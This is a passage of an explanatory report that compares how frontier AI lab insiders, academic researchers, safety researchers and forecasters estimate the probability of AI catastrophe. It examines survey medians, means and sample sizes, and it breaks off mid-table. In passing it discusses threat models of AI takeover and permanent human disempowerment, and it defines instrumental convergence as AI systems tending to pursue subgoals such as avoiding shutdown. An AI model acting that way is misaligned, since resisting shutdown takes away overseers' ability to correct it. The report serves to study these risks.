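# How frontier lab insiders' estimates of catastrophic AI risk compare with those of academics and forecasters

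## Who is being compared, and what risk are they estimating?

Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems have publicly estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Academics who study machine learning have also given estimates, mostly in surveys, as have safety researchers and professional forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a dozen estimates from well-known figures, ranging from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

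It would be useful to know where people inside the leading AI companies fall in that range, and whether they are more or less worried than people who study the technology from outside. Comparing them takes some care because the groups overlap and their estimates often refer to different events.

### The groups

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab insider is anyone who worked for one when they gave their estimate. Lab leaders are the founders, chief executives and chief scientists. Lab safety researchers work mainly on reducing the risks from advanced AI. Other lab staff train models, maintain computing clusters, sell products or deal with governments. There is no reason to assume that they think about extinction the way their chief executive does, or that they think about it much.

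An industry researcher can work at any company, and most companies that employ AI researchers are not frontier labs. A survey result for "industry" may therefore mostly describe people who build recommendation systems or medical imaging software, and who may know no more about OpenAI's next model than a professor does.

Academic machine learning researchers work at universities, and surveys usually find them through their publications. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, including company researchers as well as academics. Safety researchers at nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center or the Center for AI Safety do much the same kind of work as safety researchers at labs.

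Forecasting studies also use the labels "domain expert" and "superforecaster". A domain expert is someone the organisers recruited for knowledge of a particular risk. A superforecaster has an unusually accurate record on past forecasting questions. Both groups took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 and whose main results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament also covered nuclear weapons and biological risks, so not all of its domain experts worked on AI.

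These labels describe a person's employer, subject of work or forecasting record, so several can apply to one person. Paul Christiano ran the OpenAI team that worked on alignment, which means getting language models to do what people intend. He then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. His best-known estimates date from 2023, when he was at the nonprofit, so they do not count as a lab insider's, although his years at OpenAI presumably shaped them. Geoffrey Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who worked for Google until 2023. David Duvenaud, also a professor at Toronto, used to lead a safety team at Anthropic.

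Some people also appear in more than one kind of evidence. Grace and colleagues thank by name the survey respondents who agreed to be acknowledged, including Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent academics to warn about AI. Grey and Segerie list public estimates of above 80% for Hendrycks and 20% for Bengio. Comparing Hendrycks's public estimate with the survey's figure for "AI researchers" therefore means comparing him with a sample that includes him. One respondent among thousands hardly changes a median, but the overlap could matter in a small sample.

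Some surveys make respondents choose one job category even when more than one fits. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to pick the best description of their current work from options that included academic researcher, industry engineer or researcher, and AI safety researcher. Someone who does safety research at Anthropic could truthfully choose "industry" or "safety", and a doctoral student working on alignment could choose "academic" or "safety".

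Experts and superforecasters are not entirely separate groups either. About 42% of the XPT's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement long interested in AI risk, according to a passage from the tournament's report that a reader quotes beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group consisted entirely of domain experts, while the sceptical group consisted mainly of superforecasters.

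### The outcomes

Extinction means that no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control over their future, for instance to AI systems. An existential catastrophe is either of these, or anything else that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Grey and Segerie include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. In the forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of living people within five years.

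Extinction and permanent disempowerment are both types of existential catastrophe. A global catastrophe is defined by the number of deaths over a short period, so an event can be a global catastrophe without being an existential one, or the reverse, as some hypothetical cases show.

| What happens | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Global catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
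| AI systems take control for good, and most people live out their lives | No | Yes | No |
| A dictator uses AI to make his regime permanent, without mass killing | No | Yes | No |
| An AI-designed pandemic kills 15% of people in two years, and civilisation recovers | No | No | Yes |
| Under AI rule, births dwindle until nobody is left two centuries later | Yes | Yes | No |

Definitions of "catastrophic" differ on whether they include extinction. Grey and Segerie use the word only for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's people and from which humanity can recover, which excludes extinction. In one forecasting tournament, however, a sudden extinction would count as a global catastrophe.

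If one event includes another, it must be at least as likely. A person who gives 5% to extinction and 15% to existential catastrophe is consistent, and if one person gives the first estimate and another gives the second, they may not disagree. In the XPT, the median domain expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the chance of extinction at 6%.

Survey wording does not always match one of these categories exactly. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That is close to existential catastrophe, but a respondent could reasonably decide that it excludes a permanent human dictatorship, since some humans would still be in charge. People who cite the survey also tend to omit the second half of the phrase. For example, Grey and Segerie cite one of its answers as "extinction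 risk".

Christiano, for example, gave several estimates at once, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, made up of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years.

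Christiano's risk estimate depends on the event: 20% that most people die, 22% that AI takes over, and 46% that the future goes permanently wrong. The first two can't be added, because a takeover that kills most people counts toward both. The 46% includes the 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying without a takeover, and 15% for futures that go permanently wrong in some other way. Grey and Segerie list him at 46%.

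That list gives people's P(doom), an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term started as shorthand among the rationalists, an online community with a strong interest in AI risk, and spread more widely in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. It has no fixed meaning. Grey and Segerie point out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that many people who give a number attach no time span to it. Some numbers are also conditional, for instance on somebody building an AI that far surpasses humans. P(doom) figures from different people are therefore only roughly comparable, whichever groups those people belong to.

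### Probabilities, medians and means

All of these numbers are subjective probabilities, so each measures how strongly one person believes something. An insurer can estimate fire risk by counting past house fires, but there is no record of many civilisations building advanced AI from which to count catastrophes. When a researcher puts the risk at 10%, a fair reading is that she finds it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Someone else with the same information can honestly arrive at 1% or 40%.

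The estimates are also rough. Christiano warned that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure. Superforecasters have the advantage of a track record, but they earned it on questions with short time horizons, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

A survey usually summarizes many such beliefs as a median or a mean, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, or 19.6%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the highest answer dropped from 80% to 20%, the median would stay at 5% but the mean would fall to 7.6%.

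Surveys on AI risk tend to produce a mean well above the median. Among the 1,321 people who answered the ESPAI question about extinction or disempowerment, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A probability cannot go below zero, so when most answers are near the bottom of the scale, only the high ones can pull the mean far from the median.

Both figures are correct but have different uses. The median is the estimate of the person in the middle of the group, while the mean also gives weight to the minority who are very worried, which may make it better for pooling everybody's beliefs into a single estimate. Comparing one group's median with another group's mean is a mistake, since two groups with the same views can then appear to disagree threefold. A chief executive's public number is one person's answer, and it could be at the low end of views within the company,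 such as 1%, or at the high end, such as 80%.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about what these groups believe comes from surveys, forecasting exercises, public statements and open letters. A survey can show the range of opinion across a group, including its less prominent members, if the people who respond resemble those who don't. A forecasting tournament or panel can show what people believe after working through precisely worded questions, and sometimes whether other people's arguments change their minds. A public statement can show what one named person was willing to tell a particular audience. A signature on an open letter can show that someone publicly accepts a claim, but it doesn't give a probability. Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which a person could sincerely believe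 whether they put that risk at 1% or 50%.

### Why insiders' estimates might differ

Insiders may know more because they can see unreleased models and internal test results, and they may have a better sense of how well current safety methods work. Grace and colleagues make a milder version of this argument for AI researchers in general, saying that their familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses. They caution that these researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, which could also be true of lab insiders.

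Labs may also attract people who already held particular views. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous might join a safety team for that reason, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might join to build products. Others might refuse to work at a lab because they find the risk intolerable. It is unclear whether these choices raise or lower the average estimate among lab staff.

Who takes part in a survey could have a large effect on its results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, with a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in ESPAI. The study attributes the difference partly to the audience being self-selected. The difference can't all be attributed to selection, because the question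 was also worded slightly differently, the answers came in bands, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

Even within one survey, it is hard to tell whether knowledge or selection explains a difference in estimates. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the risk may lead people to see that it is larger, or people who are already worried may spend more time thinking about it. Grace and colleagues raise both possibilities about a similar result in the same survey and do not choose between them. If lab insiders turned out to give higher estimates than academics, either explanation could account for the difference.

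Finally, insiders have a stake in the outcome. Their salaries, shares and professional pride could make a high estimate uncomfortable to believe, or at least to say aloud. A high estimate might also help their company if it makes the product sound powerful or strengthens the case for rules that would burden smaller competitors more. Outsiders have stakes too. A nonprofit that raises money to reduce AI risk may find fundraising easier when the risk looks large, and an academic who has spent years calling the danger science fiction may be reluctant to raise their estimate.

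## Do AI authors in industry and academia give different odds of extinction?

In the 2023 ESPAI, the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, authors working in industry and authors working in academia both gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report this in one sentence of an appendix to the final version of their paper, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025.

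The two groups may still hold different views. People tend to answer this question in round numbers, so the median can be the same even when the groups' answers differ. Grace and colleagues also don't report how many people were in each group or how widely their answers varied. "Industry" includes more than frontier labs, so the result is only indirectly about them.

### The main extinction question

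Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. About half got the main version, which sets no deadline and leaves open how AI would cause the disaster. This is the version with the median of 5% and mean of 16.2% given earlier, and 47% of the 1,321 people who answered it gave a probability of at least 10%. (One passage of the paper has "greater than 10%", but the abstract and a chart both have 10% or higher, which fits the median much better.)

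A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. Another 47% answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% gave an answer between 5% and 10%.

The mean of 16.2% implies that the 47% of respondents who answered 10% or more gave an average answer between 28% and 35%. The low end assumes that everyone below 10% answered as high as the median allows. They would then contribute a little under 3 percentage points to the mean, and the 47% would contribute the other 13 or so. The high end assumes that everyone below 10% answered zero, so that all 16.2 points came from the 47%.

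So about half of the sample put the risk at 5% or less, and nearly as many gave higher answers, averaging around 30%. The median falls close to the boundary between these groups, so it would have doubled if about 40 of the 1,321 respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%. Another version of the question asked about humans being unable to control AI systems. Its median was 10%, because 51% of respondents answered at least 10%.

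A median of 5% in both industry and academia means that at least half of each group gave 5% or more. Grace and colleagues use this result mainly to argue that most AI researchers, wherever they work, see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The figures support that claim well, but they are much weaker evidence that industry and academic authors are equally worried.

### Five long-run outcomes

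Grace and colleagues also asked all respondents to imagine that high-level machine intelligence exists at some point. They defined this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The paper's appendix lists median answers by sector (industry or academia), by the region where respondents took their undergraduate degree, and by how much they had thought about the subject.

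| Outcome | Industry | Academia | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America | Studied elsewhere | Had thought more | Had thought less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 17.5% | 15% | 12% |
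| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The medians in a column don't add up to 100%, although each person's answers did, because the person in the middle on one outcome is usually not in the middle on the others.

Authors in industry gave slightly higher probabilities than academics to the two good outcomes and the same probabilities to the other three, so they seem a little more hopeful but no less worried about the worst case. Across the whole sample, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

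The gap on good outcomes is also small enough to doubt. Few people would choose 12.75% as an answer, so the industry median is probably the average of the two middle answers in a group with an even number of members. Those two answers may have been about 10% and 15%, in which case one or two different answers could have moved the median to either number.

Grace and colleagues used public information to work out whether each of 369 randomly sampled respondents worked in industry or academia, along with their gender, region, citation count and the year they began a doctorate. They then tested whether these characteristics correlated with respondents' views on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and how good or bad it would be. Most of the characteristics had no statistically significant association with the answers. Gender was one exception, with women tending to expect less extreme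 outcomes, whether good or bad. A sample of 369 could easily miss a modest difference between industry and academia, but it would probably have revealed a very large one.

### Region, prior thought and seniority

Answers to the direct question about extinction differed more by where authors had studied and how much they had thought about the question than by sector. Authors who took their undergraduate degree in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. The median was 9% for people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% for those who had thought little about it.

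These results make the match between industry and academia somewhat more informative, because they show that medians on this question can differ between groups. They don't show how large the differences are. Very few people answer between 5% and 10%, so a small difference in answers can move a group's median from 5% to 10%. If 48% of Europeans and 51% of Asians had answered at least 10%, their medians would probably have been 5% and 10%.

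On the question about long-run outcomes, every group in the table has a median of 5% for "extremely bad". That includes people who studied in Asia and people who had thought more about the subject, although both groups had higher medians than their counterparts when Grace and colleagues asked about extinction directly. Respondents in industry and academia could likewise differ on extinction despite having the same median here.

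Authors who studied in Asia do not appear to be more pessimistic overall. Their median probability for an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% for authors who studied elsewhere, and they gave less weight to outcomes that were bad on balance. They also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the other authors. People who expect very powerful AI soon may see a higher chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

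The medians for the two good outcomes were higher among industry authors, as they were among authors who had studied in Asia. If a larger share of industry authors had studied in Asia, region could explain why industry looks more hopeful. It could also hide a difference on extinction. If industry authors were less worried than academics from the same region, but more of them had studied in Asia, where the median for extinction was higher, the two effects could cancel out and leave both sectors at 5%. The published medians compare groups by one characteristic at a time, so they can't rule this out.

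The appendix contains another table on prior thought that conflicts with the medians above. In that table, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, but the table of medians lists 5% for that group. The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict too. Either at least one table contains an error or the two tables define the groups differently. The medians of 9% and 5% are safer to use because they come from the separate question about extinction, which the conflict doesn't directly affect.

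Grace and colleagues compare respondents by seniority, using the share of each group that gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This share was 57.8% among all respondents, 59% among those with at least 1,000 citations and 56.3% among those with at least 10,000. It was 48% among people who had spent 20 or more years in their field, so their median must have been below 5%. They conclude that seniority had little effect. Such shares are more useful than medians for comparing groups, because a small change in people's answers changes the share only slightly. Grace and colleagues don't report them for industry and academia.

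### How groups with the same median can differ

Earlier editions of the survey show that two groups can have the same median and different views. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports that 355 people answered the question in 2016. In 2022, 559 people answered it, and 48% of them gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. In 2023, 2,704 people answered it, that share fell to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

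The survey results limit how far apart industry and academia could be on the main extinction question. In a group with a median of 5%, at most half can have answered 10% or more. Since 47% of the whole sample did so, if three-quarters of respondents were academics and the rest worked in industry, the share must have been between 46% and 50% among academics and between 38% and 50% in industry. On that assumption, industry authors could have been somewhat less likely than academics to answer 10% or more, but not much more likely.

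There is no such limit on how high the answers above 10% went in each group. Consider two imaginary groups of 100 people each.

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 people | 25 people |
| 5% | 28 people | 28 people |
| 10% | 47 people | 27 people |
| 60% | nobody | 20 people |
| **Median** | 5% | 5% |
| **Mean** | 6.35% | 16.35% |

Groups A and B both have a median of 5%, and 47 people in each answer at least 10%. But a fifth of the people in group B, and nobody in group A, think that catastrophe is more likely than not. Comparing medians would miss this kind of difference. It might exist between people who work on the most capable models and people who don't, if close contact with the technology persuades a minority that it is very dangerous.

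Chance matters too, especially if the industry group was small. Suppose 47% of all industry authors would answer at least 10%. In a random sample of 250 of them, more than half would give such an answer about one time in six, making the sample's median 10%. In a sample of 35, this would happen more than one time in three.

The number of industry respondents could be closer to 35 than to 250. Grace and colleagues don't state whether the medians by sector cover everyone who answered or only the 369 people whose workplaces they looked up. Their breakdown of forecasts by citation count appears to use the smaller sample, since its four groups total 229 people, although 1,714 answered the question. If the medians by sector also use that sample, only about 175 people of known sector answered the main extinction question, and perhaps a few dozen of them worked in industry.

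Means, quartiles and confidence intervals for each sector would answer much of this question. Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised answers public, and AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, published a reanalysis of the 2023 edition in December 2024 with new charts and open-source code. A researcher could calculate the missing figures from the public file if it includes each respondent's sector. The file may omit sector because, combined with region and citation count, it could identify a respondent. The most useful figures would be the shares of each sector answering at least 10%, 25% and 50%, since they would show whether one sector has more people who are very worried.

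### The fourth edition

AI Impacts ran the survey for a fourth time in December 2024. Katja Grace, who has led every edition, described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, and they came out in September 2026. The figures here are from press accounts and a commentator's blog, not from the survey's own report. The fullest account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

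The organisers invited people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. They received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the main extinction question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The Czech site SMARTmania gives the same median and a mean of 18% in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

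Portfolio also gives results for all three versions of the question combined, which 1,489 people answered. Of these, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The quartiles in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a blog post by the commentator Richard Hanania, are consistent with these results. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more, some as high as 100%. The middle half of the answers therefore ranges from 1% to 25%, a factor of 25.

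The median doubled between the two editions, but the other figures moved much less.

| Result | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, main question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, main question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share answering at least 10%, all versions combined | about 46.5% | 51% |

The 46.5% is an average of the shares for the three versions in 2023, weighted by how many people answered each. An increase of four or five percentage points is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, so AI authors who answered the survey probably had become more worried. The doubling of the median overstates this change, because the share answering at least 10% only went from just under half to just over half, and few people choose a number between 5% and 10%. Part of the increase might come from differences in who responded, or in how many people got each version of the question.

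Respondents in the fourth edition also expected powerful AI sooner. According to Portfolio, they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 edition. Having less time to solve safety problems could explain a rise in worry, but this explanation doesn't fit the earlier editions well. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, yet the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell.

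These 2024 figures all describe the whole sample, so they can't show whether industry and academic authors both became more worried or the rise came mostly from one sector. The figures also don't reflect anything researchers learned from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, because the answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

Even a detailed split by sector might reveal little about frontier labs. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented, because the companies have been publishing less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. The industry authors in the sample are therefore more likely to work elsewhere, and their answers could stay the same even if opinion inside the labs changed a lot.

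## Do other expert surveys find a gap between industry and academia?

Researchers in industry and academia gave similar answers about catastrophic risk in two other surveys, much as in ESPAI, but neither collected probabilities. In the University College London (UCL) survey, researchers described what worried them most about AI. In Field's survey, they rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". A third project, run by the University of Queensland and MIT, collected probabilities, but its organisers didn't break them down by employer.

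The clearer differences between the sectors concern other subjects, such as hype, the environment and whether the public worries too much.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe the UCL survey, which ran in June and July 2024, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv since 2020. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people, of whom 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector, so the industry group is smaller than 1,000.

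The UCL team also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common.

Karanam, the team's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk as their main worry "remained consistent" between academia and industry. She doesn't give the two figures, and so few people named existential risk that the survey could only have detected a fairly large difference. At a rate of 3.4%, at most about 29 industry respondents would have named it. If the rate among academics was 3.4%, the industry rate would have had to be below about 2% or above about 5%, roughly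 one and a half times the academic rate, for the difference to be statistically significant.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy. It shows that few AI researchers put extinction first, but the survey asked each person for only one worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, because she sees it every week. The result is therefore compatible with ESPAI, in which nearly half of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

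The category was also narrow. The team counted "alignment and control" separately (4.0%), along with "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the safety category was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which could easily be a worry about catastrophe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but the UCL team did not define it.) All five categories together cover at most 12% of answers, and less if some answers were in more than one. Some people in the malicious use category may also have been thinking of mass killing. Karanam notes that few of them described a specific case.

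O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. That is a reasonable objection to using the answers as forecasts, but it matters less for comparing groups, because even badly calibrated probabilities show whether one group is more worried than another. An open question can reveal worries that nobody thought to list, but it can't show how likely people think any of them are.

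### Whether people think the risks are overstated

Field asked people directly about catastrophic risk, but few of them worked in industry. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which trains people in AI safety and funded the survey.

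Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table has the average ratings for seven of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
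| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Industry staff look slightly less worried than academics on the first three statements and slightly more worried on the next three. The groups are smaller than the headline figure of 111 participants suggests. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7, and every industry average is a multiple of 1/14. The averages fit a sample of 7 safety researchers, 55 academics and 14 industry staff.

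Industry staff were 0.30 points more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. That difference is less than one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. With 14 people, it would have disappeared if four of the industry staff had each chosen an answer one point lower.

Safety researchers differ from both groups by much more. They rated the same statement 1.7 points below academics, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance even with only seven people. Their recruitment is a better reason for caution, because most had joined an AI safety fellowship and had presumably decided that the risk was serious before Field surveyed them. The industry group would also exclude any company employees who chose the safety category, and they were probably among the most worried.

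Agreement with these statements is a poor guide to how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. Overall, 43% of participants agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 3% but often hears estimates of 50% could hold both opinions.

### Are the least informed people the least worried?

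Field also asked participants how familiar they were with terms from the AI safety literature. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their human supervisors.

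He concludes that the participants least familiar with such concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, this could affect comparisons between labs and universities, since people at a lab with a large safety team probably hear more of these arguments than a typical professor.

The data give this claim some support, but less than Field's conclusion implies. He describes unfamiliarity and low concern as "strongly correlated", but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so familiarity with the term accounts for around 5% of the variation in answers. Other comparisons look stronger. For example, 15% of participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always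 turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only 23% of participants knew the term that well, so the 15% may be three or four people.

The safety researchers could also account for most of the correlation, because they knew safety terminology and were much more worried than everyone else. By a rough calculation, if those seven people knew instrumental convergence well and most others barely knew it, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among academics or industry staff. Field doesn't report the correlation without the safety researchers, which would test this.

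As with prior thought in ESPAI, even a correlation that survived this test wouldn't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. Field's survey included a small experiment relevant to this question. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, then asked them to rate the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

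Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics are unconvinced only because they haven't seen the arguments. The test is weak, though, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Reading a few pages may also change someone's mind much less than working alongside a safety team for a year.

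People's expectations about AI's future may matter more than their knowledge of the terminology. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% expressed worries about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Field's results show a similar pattern across his groups, with safety researchers much more likely than the others to think existing methods can produce AGI. Academics and industry staff had almost the same average on that statement (2.40 and 2.29), which may help explain why their views on catastrophe were so close. This also suggests that frontier lab staff could differ from industry researchers in general if more of them expect their employers to build AGI.

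### Probabilities from the Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did ask for probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 types of AI risk over the five years from late 2025. Nearly all the experts had at least two years of experience in AI risk, governance or a related role, so the group is closer to a panel of risk specialists than to ESPAI's sample of published AI researchers.

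The project used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could explain their reasons. In October, they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with the written reasons, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior experts, and the repetition gives them a chance to correct misunderstandings.

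For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Giving 15 points to the top level counted as a 15% chance of catastrophe. Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations keep to their existing practices. In "pragmatic mitigations", they also take cost-effective steps to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

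| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe, business as usual |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as an AI race | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

These are the five risks that the experts rated most severe overall. The average probability for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones was about 17%. Eighteen of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, the probabilities for dangerous capabilities and weapons both fell to 12%, only five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

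The figures are high partly because Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe broadly. An event qualified if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A wave of cyberattacks could qualify without killing anyone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* lists these alternatives, but it opens with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", which is a stronger claim than the experts made.

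A million deaths is also far below the threshold for a global catastrophe in forecasting studies, which would now be more than 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that tournaments using this higher threshold produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The threshold explains some of the difference, and who took part probably explains some too. Some of the Delphi experts had nominated themselves, and the experts rated only risks in their own areas. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates.

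The 24 probabilities also cannot be added to get a total risk from AI, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one disaster could involve several categories. All the figures are means, so a minority of very worried experts may have raised them.

Saeri and colleagues report where the experts worked. Of the 227 who named a type of organisation, 102 were at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 9 at frontier AI companies and 30 at other companies. The paper doesn't give probabilities for any of these groups. Its results by "sector" concern which of 14 parts of the economy are most vulnerable to AI, with information, finance and national security at the top, not where the experts worked.

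Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could calculate those probabilities if the files include each expert's type of organisation. The results would be imprecise. About 44% of the panel rated dangerous capabilities, and if company employees did so at the same rate, about 17 of them rated it, including four from frontier labs. For 17 people, the margin of error around a mean like 21.5% would be roughly 13 percentage points either way. The first round would be better for this comparison than the third, because by the third, experts had twice seen everyone else's answers, which might have shrunk any initial difference between company and university staff.

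### Hype, jobs, trust and regulation

The UCL survey contains several differences between industry and academia that are easier to detect than the one on existential risk.

| Answer | Industry | Universities and research organisations |
|---|---|---|
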